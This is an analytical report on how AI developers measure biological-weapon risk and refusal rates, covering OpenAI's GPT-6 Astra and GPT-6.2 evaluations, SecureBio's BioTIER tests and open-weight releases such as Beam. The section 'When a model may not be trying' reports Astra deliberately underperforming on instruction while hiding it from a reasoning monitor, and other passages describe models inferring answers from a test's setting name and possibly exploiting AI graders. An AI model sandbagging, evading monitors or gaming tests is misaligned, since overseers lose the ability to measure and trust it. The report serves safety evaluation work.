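Astra was much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol in other areas, but not on most of these predictions. Sol scored 0.529 on packaging and 0.43 on cell entry, practically the same as Astra. Astra's clearest gain was on SHP2, where Sol scored 0.30.

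OpenAI argues that the SHP2 task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate limited Critical ability. This is a good argument about design, because a model that cannot predict the effect of one small change when given half the data is unlikely to invent something better unaided. It is a weaker argument about the Critical level as a whole, which a model could also reach by supplying ideas or running the work itself.

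The Critical thresholds are also much less certain than the High thresholds, which OpenAI tied to the measured performance of experts. OpenAI calls the Critical thresholds preliminary, expects to change them, and says they are difficult to set for the three newest tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus an empirical baseline for the evolution test. OpenAI can use a survey to learn what score would worry specialists, but no one knows what a model with Critical ability would score, because nobody has seen one yet. If the experts had settled on 0.5 for the packaging test, both Sol and Astra would have crossed it. Scores on the cell entry and evolution tests are further below their thresholds, which leaves more room for error.

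### Two tests that OpenAI retired

OpenAI also reported results from two older Critical tests for the last time. In the first, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the model was not supposed to know that. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions had inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software, which included the words "single_true".

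Someone who picks a random combination from the five, without knowing how many are correct, has about a 3% chance of getting the exact answer. The clue that only one is correct raises that chance to 20%. The clue alone could therefore bring a guesser's expected score to two-thirds of the 30% threshold.

Astra scored 0.0% on this test, down from 7.6% for Sol. A score of exactly zero is suspicious, because picking one protein at random each time would score about 20%. Astra may have answered in a form that could not earn credit, such as naming several proteins or none. If so, the zero reflects how Astra responded and is almost no evidence of what it knows about proteins.

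In the second retired test, models designed DNA sequences to attach strongly to certain proteins. A model had to beat a free design program in 90% of 550 tasks, and Astra did so in 11.27%. The grading was weak because OpenAI scored the designs with other AI models and did not make or test the sequences. A strong model might learn to exploit the graders' mistakes and raise its score without improving its designs. OpenAI's newer tests avoid this by using laboratory measurements.

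Both failures came from how a test was built. OpenAI found the first by reading what the models had done, and could not have found it from the final scores alone.

### From a high score to a dangerous model

A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI suspects that the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench are saturated and is considering retiring both. This is surprising for TroubleshootingBench, because Astra failed more than a third of its questions even with refusals counted as right. But some questions may have disputed answers, which would put the practical maximum well below 100%. A few more points also do not change a model's rating once it has passed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published eight weeks later for a life-science model, still includes TroubleshootingBench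 and the same four Critical tests.

A developer that relies only on saturated exams can also miss progress on other tasks. In tests that OpenAI summarised in its card, SecureBio found that Astra did no better than Sol on questions about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on questions about highly specialised biology (61.6% against 67.6%). But Astra did better when SecureBio tested whether the models could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Its helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for Sol's.

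Contamination is a less convincing explanation for Astra's high scores. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so that a good score reflects memory. Astra fell short on only one of the four High tests, ProtocolQA, which is also the only one that uses common published procedures. It did well on two question sets that OpenAI has good reason to think are uncontaminated. In virology, it scored 57.8% on SecureBio's original test and 57.7% on a newer version that is harder to pass by shortcuts.

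Small expert panels make the thresholds uncertain. If OpenAI had drawn its 12 TroubleshootingBench experts at random from all suitable scientists, there would be a 7% chance that none of them belonged to the top fifth, in which case the threshold would be too low. With the 19 experts on ProtocolQA, the chance is about 1%. Readers can make such checks only when a developer publishes the number of questions and experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three earlier model reports with a checklist for describing such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA, one of the better results.

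The largest assumption in replacing human trials with question sets is that a model that answers questions well can also help someone do the work. Active Site's trial detected no uplift, although it used a generation of models that already beat the average virologist on written questions, so a model can score above expert level without providing detectable uplift.

Troubleshooting questions are still relevant. If wrong advice held some of those novices back, as Rodriguez and colleagues concluded, a more accurate model would remove part of the obstacle. OpenAI described its rating as precautionary and said that further laboratory studies might change it.

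Exams also give the model a well-defined problem, and defining the problem is often the hardest part of research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, tested this with 20 decisions from real laboratory records. Each model saw everything the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next experiment. Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria on average, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although they showed that they had the knowledge when given a one-sentence hint.

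An experienced scientist can often supply such a hint, but a beginner usually can't. High exam scores may therefore exaggerate a model's value to novices more than its value to experts. This is a problem for OpenAI, which uses these exams for the novice threshold. In November, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a step towards more realistic tests, with 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data.

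### When a model may not be trying

All of these scores reflect the model's ability only if it did its best. A model that recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness, could deliberately do badly. A capable model will probably recognise a multiple-choice virology question as a test because it looks like an exam question, so the main concern is whether the model acts on that.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without being noticed. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to hide this, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming.

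The experiment showed that Astra can deliberately underperform when instructed to. It is not evidence that Astra did so on the biology tests, where OpenAI wanted its best performance. But it weakens low scores as evidence, and the decision that Astra is not Critical depends on low scores. The High rating is less affected, since Astra scored well enough to get it anyway. Slight underperformance would be enough to hide that Astra had crossed the threshold on the packaging test, but it would take a great deal on the cell entry test.

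Refusal training does not seem to explain the low scores, since the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary version on SHP2 and slightly better on cell entry and evolution. But the two versions are closely related, so both could share a tendency to underperform.

### What GPT-6.2 added

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and again rated it High for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Its scores fell slightly on the High tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical ones. He worried that the model might be underperforming on purpose, though he said this was more a general concern than a reaction to these scores.

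A slight fall could also be noise or the result of more refusals. The outside results do not suggest that the model was holding back in every area. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions of its virology test, about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did modestly better on questions about human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and specialised biology. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no distinct step up in biological ability.

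OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests behind the High and Critical decisions from "additional informational assessments". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of three new tests of ability:

- **Bio-Probe** measures whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
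- **EUREKA-Bench** measures whether a model can invent methods for making predictions in computational biology. OpenAI grades a method's accuracy and its novelty separately.
- **A lab automation test** by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated project, equivalent to several weeks of laboratory work with harmless organisms, a model can complete without guidance.

The new tests fill gaps in the older ones. Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench come closer to measuring the judgement and creativity that an expert might want from a model. The simulation is relevant to the part of the Critical definition about completing the whole cycle without a human, which the four prediction tests do not cover.

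The three tests are not yet ready to decide a rating. OpenAI calls the first two exploratory and has no threshold for the third. Bio-Probe is also very small, with only 21 experiments. Random guessing would predict at least 14 of them correctly about 9% of the time, so a model would need to score considerably higher than 14 to show that it can predict results. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and success there would not mean that a model could manage with real equipment and ordinary mishaps.

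OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to assess whether a helpful-only version could come up with ideas for biological threats. It published only their overall verdict, because the details could be dangerous. The experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new.

This evidence is useful because OpenAI considers creative ideation one of the main obstacles at the Critical level, and its prediction tests do not measure ideation. But the evidence is the opinion of two people in a pilot exercise that outsiders cannot check. Mowshowitz likewise doubted that GPT-6.2 deserved a Critical rating for biology, but was not confident that it didn't.

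## The same refusal tests repeated from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

SecureBio received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before OpenAI released the model. SecureBio ran a fixed set of requests that any public model should refuse, all for help evading DNA suppliers' screening. Pre-release versions of earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused 100% of these requests even with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

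SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version of the model, which refused 100% of requests with the filters off. In versions with the full production safeguards, the filters blocked every request throughout the assessment.

### A loss that the filters hid

Anyone who tested only the finished product would have recorded 100% both before and after the repair, and would have missed that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared. As a hypothetical example, suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 100, and the model behind it also answers one in 100. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 10,000 gets through. If the model instead refuses only 2% of harmful requests, about one in 100 gets through. A tester who sent 50 harmful requests to this weaker product would still see a perfect score about 60% of the time.

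In practice, both layers may fail on the same requests, and the second would then add less protection than this calculation suggests. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters to make shared failures less likely.

SecureBio wants the model to refuse by itself because attackers may get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. The concern about trusted customers is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI says its access programmes keep monitoring in place and still forbid the most dangerous kinds of help. But someone could misconfigure the filters for a particular product or customer, and a model that refuses without them would still provide some protection.

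A test of the model alone would have misled people in the other direction, because the public never had the early version without filters. The 2.1% describes a fault that testers caught before release. The answers also weren't all equally dangerous. In some cases the model steered the task towards harmless material before helping. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, although someone might still be able to apply the help to something harmful.

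The updated version's 100% is weaker evidence than the 100% from earlier models. By then OpenAI knew which test its model had failed, and a fix made within days might work only on requests like those in the test. The fix might also make the model refuse too much, since a model that refuses everything to do with DNA would get the same score. Testing with new requests on the same subject, mixed with harmless ones that resemble them, would help to rule out both problems.

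### Biology refusals in two sets of tests

Two series of biology tests cover the models before GPT-6.2. OpenAI runs one on the model without filters, and SecureBio runs the other, BioTIER, on the product with its safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe requests: safe answers | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, dual-use requests: safe answers | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
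| OpenAI, benign requests: no over-refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| BioTIER, requests to refuse: refused | – | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| BioTIER, benign requests: allowed | – | 99% | 95.3% |

On OpenAI's severe requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra. Unnecessary refusals doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. Astra therefore seems much safer but somewhat less useful than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did better than GPT-5.5 on all three kinds of request. GPT-5.6 Sol had given slightly more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5 and made far fewer unnecessary refusals.

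BioTIER has 542 prompts, written by specialists with PhDs and sorted into three tiers. The first covers a narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. The second covers risky research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss. The third covers ordinary biology, including some topics close to those in the second tier. A product for the general public should refuse the first two tiers and answer the third. SecureBio counts a prompt as refused if it is blocked outright or if a panel of AI models judges that the reply didn't answer the question.

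Refusal rates on BioTIER also rose greatly from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but at much lower levels. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best products refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, so Astra still refused a smaller share than they did.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 94.3% of OpenAI's severe requests without filters, but refused only 66.2% of SecureBio's with filters. The two tests use different prompts and standards. OpenAI judges answers against its own policy, while SecureBio decides for itself which topics a product should refuse. Some of the 34% that the model didn't refuse could be research questions that OpenAI means its product to answer. SecureBio also cautions that answers which are not refusals vary in how risky they are. Its combined score mixes the catastrophic and dual-use tiers, and a product that failed to refuse only dual-use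 prompts would be much safer than one with the same score that failed to refuse catastrophic ones. OpenAI's separate rows are more informative in this respect.

Suppose one in 10,000 biology requests in real use belongs in the tiers that a product should refuse. At BioTIER's rates, Astra would refuse about 2,200 more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol for each additional hazardous one it stopped. The true number is probably lower, because BioTIER's benign prompts are closer to the line between harmless and hazardous than most everyday questions are. Even 2,200 extra refusals could be worthwhile if the hazardous request might contribute to a pandemic.

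### The Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks cover a wider range of harm, including violence and extremism. The company built them from difficult conversations in real use because its models had become too good at an older standard set. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI already described recent models as close to perfect on that set. The Production Benchmarks grade the model without its filters.

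The July 2026 scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) include these two categories:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |

These are the versions that reason before answering. The scores did not improve overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 in both rows. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 models as similar to their predecessors except on gore. In September it reported that Astra performed at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations.

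### When the measure changes

OpenAI warns readers not to compare these scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. For example, in the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 85.6% on "illicit" requests. By July 2026, OpenAI had split this category in two, and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 95.5% on violent wrongdoing and 99.0% on non-violent wrongdoing. Both scores are higher than 85.6%, so the split alone can't explain the difference. The prompts or grading may have changed, or the model itself may have, since OpenAI retests the latest version of each older model.

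Within the July table, the violent wrongdoing score gets worse by two points, but comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's July score with GPT-5.1's December score would show an improvement of almost eight.

In July, OpenAI renamed its "violence" test category "gore" but did not change the test. The category measures graphic content and excludes help with violent acts, so an old "violence" score is almost no evidence of whether a model would help an attacker.

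The product behind a name can also change. In OpenAI's August update, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.9% on violent wrongdoing, up from 93.4% in July, and 90.6% on extremism, down from 96.2%. The August model was a new version for ChatGPT, and OpenAI tested it at its lowest reasoning setting, which represents most use. Both pairs of scores are correct, but the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" doesn't identify which version was tested or at what reasoning setting.

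Filters can change without any new model. SecureBio now reruns BioTIER regularly, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes several shifts:

- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the prompts it should refuse to refusing 74%. The new refusals were almost all blocks by a filter.
- Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the risky ones.
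- Grok 4.7, from xAI, went from refusing 88.5% of risky prompts to about 80% within a month.

Gemini's stricter filter did not reduce the share of benign prompts it answered, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Opus 5.5 improved on benign prompts with hardly any loss on the risky ones. Both cases suggest that a developer with a poorly targeted filter can often improve one score with little or no loss on the other. BioTIER scores should also be reported with a date, because Gemini's score changed under the same model name by more than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.2% and Astra's 82.9%.

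### Training on the test

A refusal score is meant to predict how a model will respond to requests it has not seen. If a developer trains the model on the test prompts, or on close copies of them, the score partly measures memory. For example, if 80 of a test's 100 prompts resemble the training data, the model might refuse all 80 but only 15 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. Its overall score would be 95%, but its 75% score on the unfamiliar prompts would better predict how it responds to new requests.

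The remedy is to keep some prompts out of training and report their score separately. OpenAI's biology refusal table uses held-out synthetic prompts along with material from red-teaming and real use. An attacker held out of training wrote half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak test that also produced Astra's violence scores. OpenAI publishes only the combined score for the two halves. Astra withheld unsafe help on 98.2% of severe biology jailbreaks, so even if every failure were in the held-out half, its score there would be 96.4%.

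This rules out Astra having merely memorised one attacker's prompts. But both attackers are programs built to defeat OpenAI's models, so a human with a different approach might do better. OpenAI's separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns is somewhat reassuring, because those attackers were quite different from the ones used in training and Astra improved on that test too.

### Prompts chosen because an older model failed

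GPT-5.5 scored 12.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.3% on the same severe biology jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% on the severe requests in the refusal table. As with the violence jailbreaks, the attackers had aimed these at past models.

Selecting requests this way can make a newer model look safer than the older one when it isn't. Suppose two equally safe models each give a bad answer to 10% of requests, at random. A tester runs 1,000 requests on the older model and keeps the 100 that it failed. The newer model then passes 90 of those, and the tester reports a rise from 0% to 90%. The older model would also have passed about 90 if the tester had run it on them again.

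Rerunning the older model removes the part of the effect that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from aiming prompts at that model's weaknesses. A new model may have different weaknesses, which prompts written to defeat its predecessor would tend to miss. For a fair comparison, a tester would need to give the same attackers the same time with each model.

Prompt selection can also make a newer model look worse. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around conversations that its "existing models" handled badly. If many of those failures came from GPT-5.5, the older GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 would have an advantage, because OpenAI didn't choose those prompts for their failures. This might explain some of the drop between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If a developer keeps adding its models' latest failures to a test, the test becomes harder and more useful, but its scores become a worse measure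 of progress.

### Too few requests

The extremism scores in OpenAI's July and August tables are 100%, 98.1%, 96.2%, 94.3%, 92.5% and 90.6%. They are spaced about 1.9 points apart, as they would be if the test set had 53 conversations. If so, GPT-5.4 handled all 53 acceptably and GPT-5.5 failed on four. If chance alone decided which model did better on each of those four, the same model would do better on all of them about one time in eight, so the drop from 100% to 92.5% is weak evidence of a real decline.

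Even a model with a perfect score could have a true failure rate as high as about three divided by the number of requests. That upper limit is 1% for 300 requests and between 5% and 6% for 53. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests.

Small tests are enough to detect large changes. SecureBio's 2.1% refusal rate must come from at least 47 attempts, since a single refusal in fewer would round to a higher figure, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.1% and 100%. BioTIER's rise from 66.2% to 82.9% would also be unlikely to come from chance, even if only 100 of the 542 prompts should be refused. Small changes near the top of the scale are much harder to detect. A tester would need about 2,300 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline from 99% to 98%.

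OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak test, such as 96.8% to 99.5% for Astra's score of 98.2%. It gives none in the biology refusal table, though a score of 99.8% there implies at least about 400 graded answers if OpenAI marked each one simply as safe or unsafe.

### A hundred attempts

Small differences near the top of the scale matter because a user can try again. If a model gives a safe answer with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stays safe through *n* attempts is *pⁿ*. A model that is safe 99% of the time would have about a 37% chance of staying safe through 100 attempts.

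| Safe on one attempt | Safe on all of 10 | Safe on all of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Models that score 99% and 99.8% look almost the same on a single attempt, but over 100 attempts the first will usually fail at least once and the second usually won't.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to one request in a set of 100 and never to the other 99. It also averages 99% safe answers, but repeating any of those 99 requests will never produce a harmful one. A second model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every request has the same average, but someone who keeps repeating any request will probably get a harmful answer. Testers can tell the two models apart only by running each request many times. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more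 often than the table shows, which is why OpenAI's multi-turn test requires the model to withstand every attack in a budget.

Tests of this kind also magnify grading errors. OpenAI said in August that it expected results to vary more when a test allows many attempts, because both the model and the grader have to get every case right. If a grader wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, a model that gives only safe answers still has about a 10% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts.

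In practice, account checks limit how many attempts a person gets. If OpenAI banned a user after ten harmful requests, the model that is safe 99% of the time would give no harmful answers in 90% of cases instead of 37%. OpenAI also argues that a single harmful answer matters little in biology, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help at several stages. That is plausible for a biological weapon but less reassuring for a shooting, where the attacker may have only one question left.

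### Making the comparison fair

Running the old and new models side by side would fix most of these problems. Both should get the same requests, with the same grader, policy and reasoning setting, and neither should have been trained on those requests. The tester should choose the requests before seeing how either model does, include harmless ones, and repeat each several times. The tester should also report results for the bare model and the filtered product in separate columns, along with the number of requests and the dates.

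OpenAI's deployment simulation comes close to this for ordinary use. OpenAI samples past conversations with GPT-5.5 at random, rather than picking ones that a model failed, and includes only users who allow it to use their data. The new model and GPT-5.5 each rewrite the last reply in these conversations, and OpenAI compares how often their rewrites contain disallowed content. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as many violations overall as GPT-5.5.

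A random sample has the opposite weakness to a set of hard cases, because it contains very few people planning an attack. If they account for one conversation in a million, a sample of 100,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. The simulation can therefore show that a new model is no worse for the public without showing how it handles the rarest and most serious requests, so developers need both kinds of test.

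### Checking for lost ground

Two models can have the same average score but fail on different requests. Suppose an old model fails 15 requests out of 300, and its successor handles those 15 correctly but fails 15 others. Both score 95%, but the new model helps with 15 requests that the old one refused. A regression test looks for this kind of loss by rerunning cases that earlier versions had learned to handle.

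Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing against the model and its safeguards together, and found no material regressions. This is good evidence that old weaknesses remained fixed, but it can't rule out new ones. In the same round of testing, OpenAI also searched for new methods and found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help with software attacks. The company then added protections against them.

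Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol lost some of that resistance. In its card, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says it responded by changing which risky requests both models refuse. Mowshowitz welcomes the plain reporting and describes the problem as partly mitigated. The loss suggests that Astra's jump from about 10% to 98% on severe biology jailbreaks may not last. Models learn to refuse through training, and a developer that retrains a model for other purposes can unintentionally weaken its refusals.

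OpenAI's remedy also makes the next comparison harder, because a model that refuses more kinds of request may block a disguised harmful one without being any better at recognizing the disguise. Its jailbreak score would recover, but some legitimate researchers would get refusals they did not get before. To find out whether GPT-6.2 regained the lost skill or just refuses more, a tester would have to run the jailbreaks and the harmless biology requests on the same version, with the filters off.

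## Beam and the testing of models that anyone can download

OpenAI could repair the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and keep its filters on in the meantime, because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model answers. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. The developer can't enforce filters on a private copy, ban its user or recall it.

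Users can also remove the model's refusals. For this reason, Thinking Machines, which developed the open model Inkling, concludes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard. A release decision therefore has to depend mainly on what the model can do without refusals, and on how much that adds to what people can already download.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models had often estimated the danger from how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called this a key flaw, because an attacker can change the released version. They instead tested a version that OpenAI had deliberately made as dangerous as it could and never released.

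OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an attacker could not bring the model up to the High threshold, and that releasing it would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The version fine-tuned to be more harmful scored below o3 overall, a model OpenAI had rated below High. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological ability without significantly advancing the frontier, and that conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

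The comparison with other open models was uneven because OpenAI had trained only gpt-oss to be more dangerous. This probably overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to the others, which is a safer error than understating it. The comparison with the High threshold could understate the danger, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better effort might have drawn more capability out of the model.

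### What Reflection tested

*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection AI published the weights of Beam, its first open model, on 16 October 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is dated November, by which time nobody could reverse the release.

For biological weapons, Reflection rates Beam "Limited", its term for a model that does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Reflection gave Beam and 12 other open models the same biology tests.

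| Question set | Beam | Human expert reference | Beam's rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Highly specialised biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |

Beam's first place on human pathogens means little, because the top five models scored within one point of each other and the set has only 100 questions. The scores support Reflection's claim that Beam is no great advance on other open models. Beam also scored far above the expert reference on every set, but a rating based only on comparison with other models leaves this out.

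Beam ranked 11th on each of two longer DNA design tasks. On one of them it averaged 27.9%, but its best of three attempts averaged 51.6%, the fifth-highest result. The best-of-three score matters more for an open model, because someone with a private copy can retry without anyone noticing.

On BioTIER, SecureBio's set of risky and harmless biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 prompts that a public product should refuse. Only one other model refused more. Gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, and the remaining ten refused 35.9% or less. Beam answered 97.2% of the benign prompts. These are good results for ordinary users, who will mostly run the model as published, but they provide almost no evidence about how the model would respond to an attacker who has removed its refusals.

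### Twenty people and two open models

Reflection also ran a small human trial to test whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3 would. Kimi K3 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An outside firm recruited people with no scientific or technical education and no more than an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan involving one dangerous pathogen, using only the assigned model.

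Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that had worked with Amazon on its trial of 527 people, built the rubric with outside specialists. The rubric had 14 weighted items, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far a plan got through the necessary stages in order. An expert graded the plans.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
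| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

Reflection says the result is not statistically significant. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined points. If that person had swapped groups with someone who scored zero, and had done equally well with Beam, Beam's group would have averaged 6.0 and Kimi K3's 1.0. The number of people who scored above zero is also weak evidence of a difference between the models. If the choice of model made no difference, random assignment would still split three such people two to one, in either direction, 79% of the time.

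Reflection lists other limits. As in earlier written trials, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial covered only one pathogen, so the result may not apply to other threats.

Beam's refusals may have lowered its users' scores too. Beam refused far more of the BioTIER prompts than Kimi K3 did, and Reflection does not describe removing Beam's refusals for the trial or report how often either model refused a participant. Any reduction in scores that came from refusals would disappear in a copy of Beam altered to remove them.

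Reflection sees slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, but concludes only that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Even that conclusion is too strong, because the trial had no group working without a model and so could not measure uplift over the internet. Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional success. One of the ten scored above zero, so the true share among similar people using Beam could be as high as about 45%. The score of 56 also needs explaining, because a rare success matters more than the median when the possible harm is a pandemic.

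In deciding whether to release Beam, Reflection considered the trial result alongside those from the question sets, the longer tasks and the refusal tests. It also considered the practical barriers to making a weapon and the wide availability of similar models. It judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

The question sets are the best support for that judgement. Reflection did not run its biology tests on a version of Beam with the refusals removed, but this probably made little difference to the question-set scores. On specialised biology, for example, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and leaving out those refusals raised its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. Thinking Machines tested a version of Inkling with the refusals removed and found no new uplift compared with existing open models. That is more direct evidence about the version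 an attacker would use.

### Government tests of Chinese models

An independent baseline would make these comparisons more convincing, but government testers have published little about the biological abilities of open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has tested a series of Chinese models since 2025. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on cyber attacks, software, science and mathematics, and found it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the frontier.

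CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses biology questions only to test safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. It also did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

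CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI had applied its High safeguards even to the older GPT-5, but no one can impose such safeguards on private copies of GLM-5.2. CAISI compared general ability, so its finding doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 in biology.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly tested Kimi K3, the model that Reflection chose as its baseline. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, covers only cyber attacks, so it does not check the model's biological ability. Testing methods may improve, since NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

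### The marginal-risk argument

Reflection's decision depends on a line of reasoning that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) helped to set out. An evaluator chooses a baseline, takes existing defences into account and asks how much risk an open release would add. For a model such as Beam, the argument is:

1. A release adds risk only if it makes some harm easier than it already is.
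2. An equally capable model is already available to download, and nobody can recall it.
3. Withholding the new model would therefore prevent little or no harm.
4. It would also deprive the public of the new model's benefits, so the developer should release it.

The argument works if the two models are equal in every way that matters to an attacker. Similar test scores do not guarantee this. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may differ in how easy they are to run or how often they invent facts. Reflection promotes Beam as needing three to four times less computing than many models of its class, and a model that needs less computing could bring an existing ability to more people. The difference in computing probably matters little to a novice writing one plan, but it could matter more to someone running long automated tasks.

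A more serious objection is that developers can repeat the argument. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small additions of risk eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. Suppose a developer may release a model if its score on a biology test is no more than three points above that of the best existing open model, and experts would have set a fixed limit of 50. A series of releases could pass 50 even if each one met the three-point rule.

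| Model | Score | Gain over the best open model | Moving baseline | Fixed limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | – | – | Pass |
| B | 43 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 45 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| D | 48 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| E | 51 | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| F | 53 | 2 | Pass | Fail |

Every release passes the comparison with its predecessor, but F scores 13 points more than A and would have failed if it had come directly after A. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because a score near 50% on a 100-question test has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A developer might therefore describe a model as comparable to its rivals when it is several points ahead. A 20-person trial could miss a much larger difference.

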